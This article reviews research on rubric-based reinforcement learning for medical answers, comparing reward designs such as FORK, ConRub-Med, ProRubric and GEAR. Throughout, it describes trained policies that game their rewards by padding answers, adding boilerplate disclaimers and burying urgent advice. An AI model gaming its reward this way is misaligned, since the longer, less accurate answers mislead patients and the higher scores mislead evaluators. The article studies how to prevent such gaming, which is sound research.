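The judges' instructions probably account for part of the result. Judges were told to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and the trained model's answers are close to the first kind. The scale for factual correctness, which also counts errors instead of measuring their share, gives a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long would therefore score lower even if its claims were just as reliable on average.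 This strict standard may well be right for patients, since any false claim can mislead them. All the judges were language models, so we don't know how physicians would have chosen.

Completeness and overall quality diverged less on HealthBench questions, where completeness rose by 0.84 points and overall quality fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effect consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which contain more criteria about errors. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges didn't use them, so the rubrics can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less. A likelier reason is that answers lengthened less on HealthBench, growing to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the medical training set's test questions.

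### Where the rubric weight lies

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while absence criteria require it to be correct or to leave something out. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions into these types, and the reference judges' verdicts show how training changed the share of each type that the answers met.

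| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Topics to mention | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
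| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The share of presence criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points, and the share of absence criteria met fell by 2.0. After weighting, the rise added about 13.4 points to the reward on a scale of 0 to 100, and the fall subtracted about 0.2. Violating every absence criterion would have lowered the reward by only 4.4 points, about a third of the gain from presence criteria.

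This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. RubricHub also left out negative weights because its judge did poorly at grading criteria that carried them.

Safety disclaimers improved most, by 34.9 points. They are also among the easiest additions to make, since a policy can end every answer with nearly the same sentence. However, the rubric-free judges rated the trained model slightly lower for safety.

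Mahmoud and colleagues followed each question through eight checkpoints and correlated changes in its rubric scores with other changes in the answers. Comparing each question only with itself matters because hard questions tend to have both low coverage and many errors, which can hide a rise in errors with coverage when all questions are pooled. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria had no relation to length.

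Presence scores had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (-0.01), so the answers seem to have gained errors mostly by making more claims rather than less reliable ones. The small improvement on criteria that forbid incorrect statements also fits this explanation.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. Length, coverage and false claims all rise during training, so anything else that changes during training could be responsible. They did not train a policy on a balanced rubric to see whether the decline disappeared. Another possible explanation is that adding up criteria lets many easy ones outweigh an important one, whether they reward additions or penalise errors.

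### New criteria and heavier weights

If missing penalties are the cause, adding them should help. One approach is to write new criteria during training, as the policy's faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called OnlineRubrics. At each step, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, such as the base model, and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the question's rubric, and the grader scores the answers on the longer list.

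In Rezaei and colleagues' example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds that the precipitate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks. Comparing the two could produce a criterion that favours the first.

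They justify the method with a bound on the training error. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over an ideal set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Let $w_I$ be the weights of the missing criteria and $f_I$ the verdicts on them, each 0 or 1. The reward used in training leaves out the term $w_I \cdot f_I$, which can't exceed the total size of the missing weights, $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$. If $g_U$ is the ideal gradient (the direction in which the true reward would push the policy) and $g_R$ the one that training uses, then

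$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The largest possible error shrinks as the total weight of the ideal criteria missing from the rubric falls. But adding a criterion lowers this bound only if the criterion belongs to the ideal set, and this reasoning depends on the grader's verdicts being correct.

OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8 per cent over fixed rubrics on general and scientific tasks. *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) tested it and two simpler changes on medicine. One change adds two generic criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The other keeps the criteria but tells the grader to increase the weights of those that require something to be absent, so that an answer loses at least as many points by violating one as it could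 gain by adding content.

All the runs trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 12,519 medical questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions. The coverage and length figures below are for the RubricHub test questions.

| Reward | Coverage | Win rate over base model | Win rate on HealthBench | Length in characters |
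|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | – | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Absence criteria reweighted | 36.4% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |

None of the changes came close to making the trained model preferable to the base model, and all of them left its answers more than three times as long as the base model's. With the generic criteria, the model met 34.0 per cent of the rubrics' own absence criteria, compared with 37.2 per cent under the standard reward and 40.4 per cent before training.

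The generic criteria probably fail because the grader gives only one verdict on each for the whole answer. A 9,000-character answer will almost certainly contain at least one unnecessary sentence. If every answer to a question fails the criterion, it doesn't distinguish between them and has no effect on GRPO's advantages. Once an answer has failed, more padding brings no further penalty from that criterion. Reweighted absence criteria have the same weakness. The grader also chooses their weights separately for each answer, so it may judge two answers to the same question on different scales.

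OnlineRubrics may fail for another reason. Its instructions specify positive weights, and two answers often differ because one includes something the other omits. The new criteria can therefore reward adding more content, which would explain why OnlineRubrics had the highest coverage.

Writing penalties by hand is another option. Yang and colleagues mention RIFL, a method that adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, but point out that someone has to write them.

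These results count against the simplest version of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that absence criteria only need more weight, but they are consistent with a broader version, that the problem is that extra sentences go unpenalised.

The standard reward did much worse here than in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-grader run, where answers averaged 5,778 characters. Both studies limited answers to about 2,000 tokens (roughly 9,000 characters of English), so many of the longer answers probably hit that limit. In one example, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The policy gives a reasonable answer and signs off with "Stay well! Qwen". It then adds emergency warnings and signs off again, explains the same mechanisms and medicines in more detail, signs off a third time, and starts another list of medicines before the text cuts off. This breakdown,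 which is more extreme than ordinary wordiness, partly explains the low win rate.

### Scoring every sentence

*Eat Your Precision* proposes a reward called FORK that combines recall and precision. It treats the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, so adding an unnecessary or incorrect sentence lowers it.

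A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions. For each criterion that the answer meets, the grader identifies the sentences responsible. Each criterion has one credit to give, which it divides equally among its sentences. If $m_{ji}$ is 1 when sentence $i$ contributes to criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ sentences contribute to that criterion, the sentence's total credit is

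$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

A sentence that alone satisfies a criterion gets a full credit, while ten sentences that make the same point get a tenth each. The grader then reads the sentences with their credits and sets a threshold $\tau$ for that answer. Its instructions recommend a low threshold when the question calls for a list or a series of steps, and a higher one when a few points would do. A sentence is necessary ($N_i = 1$) if its credit reaches the threshold. Separately, the grader decides whether the sentence is correct ($C_i = 1$), and one false claim is enough to fail it. For an answer with $n$ sentences,

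$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\, C_i, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $F_\beta$ is the reward. The main version sets $\beta$ to 1, which weighs the two equally; higher values favour recall.

Answer B gives the man with chest pain a tidy overview but never tells him to call an ambulance. It met five criteria and had a recall of 10/15, or 0.67. Suppose it has 20 sentences, two of which do not contribute to any criterion, and the threshold is 0.20.

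| Criterion | Contributing sentences in B | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why a heart attack must be excluded | 1 | 1.00 |
| Says what to do while waiting | 2 | 0.50 |
| Recommends follow-up | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gives lifestyle advice | 6 | 0.17 |
| Mentions other possible causes | 7 | 0.14 |

Only the first five of B's 20 sentences reach the threshold. If all five are correct, B's precision is 5/20 = 0.25 and its reward is 0.36. Answer A, which does tell him to call an ambulance, has a recall of 0.53. If nine of its ten sentences are necessary and correct, its precision is 0.9 and its reward is 0.67. A now gets a higher reward than B, although B has the higher recall.

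However, B loses because it is padded, not because it leaves out the ambulance. If the policy trimmed B until its precision was also 0.9, B would score 0.77 and win again. FORK removes the incentive to pad but doesn't make the most important criterion decisive.

The formula's harmonic mean prevents a policy from earning a high reward by saying very little. A response consisting of one true and necessary sentence, with a recall of 0.05, would score 0.53 on a simple average of precision and recall, but only 0.10 on the F-score. When training used the simple average, recall ended at 26.2 per cent instead of 32.5, while precision was only 2.1 points higher.

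With FORK, the trained model beat the base model in 68.0 per cent of comparisons on RubricHub questions and 74.1 per cent on HealthBench. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under the standard reward. Coverage was 32.5 per cent, about 3 points lower than the standard reward's. (The paper's abstract describes a rise from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent over the original reward, but 10.6 is the figure for OnlineRubrics. The standard reward scored 3.1.)

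The rubric-free ratings show where the improvement lies.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Base model | Standard reward | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

FORK does better than the standard reward on every measure. Compared with the base model, it makes answers more complete and safer, but slightly less accurate and relevant, and clearly less concise. It mostly prevents the loss of accuracy that the standard reward causes.

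Much of the benefit comes from scoring each sentence, even without dividing credits. When the grader judged only whether each sentence was necessary and correct, the win rate was 44.0 per cent. A reward based only on the grader's preference between two answers reached 65.4 per cent, but with lower coverage.

The credits are meant to address the grader's weakness at judging necessity directly. On 40 sample answers, its direct judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. To test the credits, the researchers deleted sentences from 40 base-model answers, starting with those the method marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly changed until they had removed about 40 per cent of the sentences.

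That test can't detect a useful sentence that the rubric doesn't cover. Such a sentence has no effect on the standard reward, but it lowers precision under FORK. If the chest-pain rubric omits the warning that the man shouldn't drive himself to hospital, a policy could lose reward for giving it. The higher safety rating suggests that FORK doesn't remove many warnings on average, but an incomplete rubric does more harm when everything outside it counts against the answer.

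The win rates also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. With a different prompt, taken from Rezaei and colleagues, FORK's win rate on RubricHub questions rose from 68.0 to 84.8 per cent, and that of a FORK variant with precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent. *Eat Your Precision* left the standard reward out of this check because its win rates were already so low. A large change in those rates seems possible too, and the same uncertainty applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' 78.4 per cent. FORK's answers beat the base model's under both prompts, but it is less certain how badly the standard reward does.

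### Giving false statements a negative score

ConRub-Med, which Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each criterion a verdict of "correct", "missing" or "wrong", and penalises errors through the verdict instead of the rubric. A wrong statement subtracts one credit, the same amount that a correct one adds, and the reward is the average over all criteria.

When grading has three verdicts and a wrong statement loses a credit, a policy gains on average from guessing only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose it could add a statement about a drug's dose that has a 40 per cent chance of being right and a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. With yes-or-no grading, the statement scores 0.4 credits on average and omitting it scores 0, so guessing always raises the policy's expected score. With three verdicts, the statement scores 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 on average, so the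 policy does better to leave it out.

The rubrics contain only positive requirements. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria for each question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removes those with errors or contradictions and groups the ones that mean the same thing. A group stays only if it includes criteria from all three models. An audit then rewrites or drops criteria that reward leaving something out, such as "does not mention antibiotics", but keeps those that require a safety fact, such as stating that bupropion is contraindicated in people with eating disorders. Each final rubric has at most ten specific criteria and two general ones, for factual correctness and appropriateness, all with equal weight. The full set covers 5,166 questions, about 90 per cent of them medical.

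Two medical experts compared ConRub-Med criteria with criteria from a single model on 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Both rated 99.3 per cent of the ConRub-Med criteria clinically relevant, against 86.8 and 86.0 per cent for the single-model ones. But because all three models must agree on a criterion, the rubric will leave out an important warning if only one of them produces it.

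Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with yes-or-no grading and with three-verdict grading. Late in training, the reward was higher with yes-or-no grading (0.780 to 0.802) than with three verdicts (about 0.75). But the average score over six medical benchmarks was lower with yes-or-no grading, at 49.26 against 51.51 for three verdicts on the same rubrics. They consider this consistent with reward hacking under yes-or-no grading.

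The difference in reward is weak evidence by itself, because the same answers would score lower with three verdicts. If 3 to 5 per cent of verdicts were "wrong", that alone would produce the gap.

The benchmark gain is more meaningful but uneven. Half of it comes from PubMedQA, where the score rose from 64.8 to 71.6. The base model had scored 76.4, so the three verdicts recovered part of the loss from training. Most of the rest comes from HealthBench-Hard and a diagnosis test, and the other three benchmarks changed by a point or less. Each policy also comes from a single training seed.

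Grading with three verdicts instead of yes or no shortened answers only slightly. Near the end of training, they averaged 5,223 tokens with yes-or-no grading, 4,738 with three verdicts and 4,481 with the complete method. Even the shortest average is roughly 20,000 characters, twice the length of the answers that lost 97 per cent of comparisons in *Eat Your Precision*. The reward penalises length only beyond 6,144 tokens. A true but unnecessary paragraph isn't penalised below that limit, and a false statement outside the specific criteria can affect only the two general ones. Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks don't include a rubric-free comparison with the base model's medical answers, so it isn't known whether readers would prefer the longer ones.

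The complete ConRub-Med method also handles groups in which every answer receives the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. These ties became more common as the policy improved, rising from 2.8 per cent of groups in the first pass to 7.7 per cent in the third. In most of them, all eight answers had perfect scores. ConRub-Med splits the tied answers into four pairs and has a judge choose the better answer in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets -1. Otherwise, both get 0.

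The question in one tied group asked for a radiation dose rate. One answer correctly gave 2.14 units per hour. The other mistook the hourly figure for a rate per second, multiplied it by 3,600 and got 7,690. The grader gave both full marks on all seven criteria, even though one criterion specified 2.14, so this was a grader error and not a gap in the rubric. The pairwise judge chose the correct answer in both presentation orders.

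Such corrections were rare. The judge gave a consistent preference in 120 of 3,388 pairs, which affected 90 of the 15,456 groups in the run. The medical average rose only from 51.51 to 51.76, but the score on an instruction-following test rose from 44.4 to 74.7, compared with 87.3 for the base model. Zhu and colleagues attribute this gain to the pairwise step and note that the advantage appeared at four successive checkpoints. But those checkpoints all come from the same two runs, and it would be surprising if 0.6 per cent of the groups made a 30-point difference. Chance variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation, and ruling it out would require training with more seeds.

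## Scores that let easy criteria outweigh the critical one

Most of the remedies so far change the criteria or the verdicts but still add up the results as before. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, argues that the main fault is in this addition. Even if a rubric listed the right criteria and a grader judged each one correctly, training could still produce worse answers, because points for easy criteria can make up for points missed on the critical one.

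### The argument from compensation

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, which has weight $w_i$. Under a weighted sum with positive weights, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at a constant rate:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A weighted sum pays a fixed price for each criterion, however hard it is to meet and whatever else the answer contains.
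2. Criteria differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, while a reminder to drink enough water costs it almost nothing.
3. A policy that maximises expected reward therefore gains most cheaply from the easy criteria.
4. Points are interchangeable, so these gains can make up for missing the decision that matters.

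The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what GRPO will do. The first step is arithmetic, and the claim about difficulty fits the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy improved nearly three times as much on safety disclaimers as on specific statements. The last step shows only that a policy can miss the critical decision without scoring lower overall, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

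### Coverage rose and appropriateness fell

In the paper, training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness, which the physicians' consensus criteria measure, from 54.1 to 26.0. These scores are averages of three training runs, and appropriateness fell in all three. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

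The size of the fall depends on the judge. The scores above came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training grader, put the 4B model's fall at only about 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores, 33.7 before training and 14.4 after. Without the rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 per cent.

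This policy's answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to several pages and failed two of the physicians' criteria. The first prohibits burying urgent advice, and the second requires the model to find out whether the baby needs emergency care or to explain what to do in the likely situations. The policy trained with the paper's remedy met both criteria in 5,277 characters, about half the length of the first answer.

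The paper's clearest examples, including the emergency answer with a late instruction to call 911, don't quite match this argument. The argument applies to a policy that leaves out the critical advice and has to earn the lost points elsewhere. In these examples, the policy gives the advice but buries it, which loses no points, so it has nothing to compensate for.

### Groups that must hold together

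The paper's remedy is called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. In triage, these phases are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group's weight counts toward the score only if all its criteria are met.

Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, either by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a penalised behaviour, and 0 otherwise. For group $k$, let $W_k$ be the total weight of its criteria, ignoring minus signs. Let $v_k$ be the product of their $q_i$, which is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds. The reward is

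$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k\, v_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The expected reward now rises with $p_i$, for a criterion $i$ in group $k$, at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_m W_m} \times \Pr(\text{all the other criteria in group } k \text{ hold})$$

This assumes that the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, so the probability is the product of the other criteria's $p_j$.

Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria carries half the total weight. Under a weighted sum, meeting one criterion always adds 0.17 to the reward. Under ProRubric, it adds 0.41 on average if the policy meets each of the other two 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.02 if it meets each of them 20 per cent of the time. ProRubric therefore rewards completing one group more than meeting single criteria in several groups.

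Grouping doesn't penalise faults that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group. This sentence describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest is. In practice, the training judge reads a rewritten description of the group, including the clause, and returns one verdict rather than multiplying separate ones.

The chest-pain example shows the effect. Answer A tells the man to call an ambulance and explains why. Answer B covers everything except the ambulance. Answer C meets all six criteria but gives the emergency advice two-thirds of the way down.

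| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8/15 | 10/15 | 15/15 |
| Ambulance and heart attack grouped (weight 8), other four grouped (weight 7) | 8/15 | 7/15 | 15/15 |
| Same groups, with a clause against delaying the emergency advice | 8/15 | 7/15 | 7/15 |
| Ambulance and what to do while waiting grouped (weight 7), other four grouped (weight 8) | 0/15 | 8/15 | 15/15 |

With the first grouping, B loses its three points for explaining the heart attack because it doesn't mention the ambulance, so A now beats B. It beats C only because of the failure clause. A grouping that makes clinical sense can also make the problem worse. The last row groups the ambulance with what to do while waiting, and A then scores nothing and B wins by more than before.

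In a real ProRubric rubric, success on some groups of criteria can also make up for failure on others. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 criteria into four groups. Each group's weight comes from the weights of its criteria, so recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, while listing possible causes has 118. An answer that fails the emergency group and satisfies the rest would still earn 75 per cent of the reward.

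### Which changes helped

The paper tests whether aggregation causes the fall by changing one part of the method at a time. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs per reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
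| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Criteria grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

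The cleanest test groups the criteria without changing their wording or adding failure clauses. This grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and all three of its runs scored higher than any run with the weighted sum. At 8B parameters, it recovered 11.4 points.

According to the paper, appropriateness fell through longer answers, but length was not the underlying cause. Halving the response limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point, which is within the variation between runs. ProRubric with partial credit scored ten points higher than the weighted sum, with answers of almost the same length. A tighter limit shortens answers but doesn't change what earns points, so the policy can still fill them with easy items.

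Length alone therefore doesn't explain the fall, but it may still have done harm, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A strong KL penalty brought both length and appropriateness back near their original levels, though mostly by stopping the policy from learning.

The reweighting result is harder to reconcile with the compensation argument. The paper tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed those of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. If the policy were neglecting critical decisions because they earned too few points, tripling their weights should have helped at least somewhat, but it didn't. A response that buries the critical advice already earns those points, so raising the weights doesn't reward moving the advice to the top.

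Scoring the whole checklist at once did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting or grouping. The judge reads all the criteria and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. At 8B, this method scored 47.6 and ProRubric scored 45.8. A single mark is harder to audit because it doesn't identify the criteria the answer failed. In the paper's edit tests, this judge also marked answers down for a needless high-risk test, although no criterion forbade one. Holistic scoring could therefore work partly because the judge adds penalties that the rubric lacks.

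It's unclear whether ProRubric's rewriting and failure clauses improve medical answers more than verbatim grouping does. The 1.9-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, and GPT-5.6-luna scored verbatim grouping higher (22.4 against 20.3). DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the answers, which could favour the method. However, in the only run where another model wrote the groups, the score changed by less than two points. Because partial credit also worked, the paper doesn't claim that all-or-nothing groups are best.

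### Why every variant stays below the untrained model

Every variant in the table lost at least 17 points of appropriateness compared with the untrained model. The paper attributes the remaining loss to adding the groups' scores together. Extra material can still complete another group, so ProRubric's answers remain three times as long as the untrained model's.

The paper's own controls count against this explanation. Using a single group or giving one mark for the whole checklist leaves no separate scores to add up, yet both controls scored about the same as ProRubric. With a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers received identical rewards, which gave GRPO no training signal. That should have slowed any harmful drift, but appropriateness still fell to 36.9.

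A lenient grader may explain more of the remaining damage. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5 per cent of the physicians' positive criteria. This share rose to between 44 and 46 per cent after training with the weighted sum. The training grader, Doubao-mini, is related to Doubao-lite. If it also overlooks buried advice, combining its verdicts differently can repair only part of the damage. Training with a stronger grader would test this.

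The paper describes the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the rubric criteria. Judge models that didn't see a rubric disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in 67 per cent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 per cent.

### Are missing penalties to blame instead?

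Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that reward additions and leave many errors unpenalised, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the same criteria produce better answers when combined differently. The results in medicine support both explanations.

The best evidence for the missing-criteria view comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix. It added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as verbatim grouping did, without reducing coverage. The same criterion raised ProRubric's score from 36.8 to 43.1 and holistic scoring's from 36.7 to 44.1. Each remedy therefore helps even when the other is in place.

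The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the gain isn't surprising, and the paper leaves the criterion out of ProRubric for that reason. The criterion also has as much weight as an average group. The training judge applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the untrained model's answers that the judge had failed on this criterion, and rated 52 per cent of those verdicts unwarranted. Even a badly judged criterion seems able to help if it penalises unrequested material.

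The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question and include negative weights, while the medical rubrics have about 30 criteria, all positive. The paper measured appropriateness across subjects with four general criteria. Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness in science by 11.2 points, so including some penalties doesn't prevent a decline.

Regrouping alone recovered little in science. Verbatim grouping gained 2.6 points in one run, and holistic scoring gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points across three runs. Rewriting the criteria one by one gained about 2 points. Only the full ProRubric method made a clear difference, gaining 7.5 points on average.

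The paper's explanation is that science criteria require work, such as deriving a threshold energy. Naming a topic doesn't satisfy them, so the policy adds correct but unrequested detail instead. A judge may also struggle to check several such derivations in one verdict. ProRubric turns the science rubrics' pitfalls into failure clauses, so its advantage in science may come partly from stronger penalties. The paper tested removing those clauses only in medicine.

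With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 7.1 points in dialogue but rose by 16.0 points in writing. Verbatim grouping recovered the loss in dialogue in the one run that used it. The subjects differ in both tasks and rubrics, and comparing only four of them can't show which difference matters. For medicine, the most defensible conclusion is that summing the scores causes part of the fall in appropriateness, missing criteria cause another part, and fixing either one alone isn't enough.

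### Credit that depends on other credit

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the separate criteria but connect them in a graph. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for one criterion when the answer fails another that it depends on. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score $a_i$ is

$$a_i = p_i \prod_j \big[\,1 - (1 - \lambda_{ji})(1 - a_j)\,\big]$$

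where the product runs over the criteria $j$ that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ sets how much credit survives when criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when criterion $i$ doesn't apply at all unless $j$ holds.

In the chest-pain rubric, calling an ambulance could be a strong prerequisite for the four least urgent criteria. B would then keep 20 per cent of its seven points for those criteria, plus its three points for explaining the heart attack, and score 4.4/15. A would keep its 8/15. Unlike the second grouping in the table, this rule doesn't penalise A for leaving out less important advice.

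Lv and colleagues tested GEAR on 500 HealthBench conversations, with three training runs for each result.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Strict gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |

Strict gating uses the same graph but removes the dependent credit completely, and it did worse than the weighted sum. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because strict gating discards valid credit when the judge makes a mistake. A random graph also did slightly worse than the weighted sum, so the dependencies have to make sense. GEAR's advantage was about the same when GPT-4.1 graded the answers with HealthBench's official method.

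Writing the dependencies into the criteria and adding up the scores recovered a little over half of GEAR's gain, averaged over medical, writing and legal tests. So both the wording of a rubric and the way its scores are combined matter here too. GEAR can't restore a criterion that the rubric leaves out, so if the chest-pain rubric didn't mention an ambulance, no credit could depend on it.

These results don't show whether GEAR prevents the loss of appropriateness. HealthBench's overall score can rise while answers become harder to use, and the results compare GEAR with the weighted sum, not with the untrained model. People preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 73 per cent of non-tied comparisons, but Lv and colleagues say this reflects perceived fit with the rubric rather than expert judgement of the facts.

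### Dropping, clipping and reshaping scores

Rubric dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested on medical questions, omits random criteria at each training step. Before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropout changes only the scale of the average comparison between two answers. It has a larger effect after standardisation. Suppose dropout keeps three of the six chest-pain criteria. Answer A scores higher in all 10 selections that include the ambulance criterion, and answer B scores higher in the other 10. If the group contains two As and two Bs, the updates cancel on average, whereas scoring on all six criteria would favour B every time.

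Dropout makes it harder for easy criteria to compensate for failing a heavily weighted one, but it doesn't make that criterion decisive. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's acceptance rate for context-awareness criteria from 31.3 to 44.0 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed on this measure.

Dropout is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates, because the model can still earn reward from one copy when the other is dropped. If two copies are each dropped independently half the time, both are gone in only a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues tested block dropout, which removes similar criteria together, and it outperformed ordinary dropout in medicine and science at every model size. They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. Late in training,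 it scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2 of the ordinary weighted sum. Giving these criteria more weight may shift the reward toward the ones that the policy is learning to exploit.

A criterion's effective weight in training may differ from its assigned weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that give continuous scores. They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The effective weight is the assigned weight times the reward gain. If the gain is 0.3 for the ambulance criterion and 1.0 for lifestyle advice, their assigned weights of 5 and 1 become effective weights of 1.5 and 1.

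Equalising the gaps made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to calculate the gaps. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. Their alternative, clipping extreme scores to a range estimated from the sampled answers, raised the share to 77.2 per cent. They trained policies only on writing prompts, so the effect of clipping on medical training is unknown. Clipping also limits the influence of a critical criterion unless the rubric gives it a larger weight.

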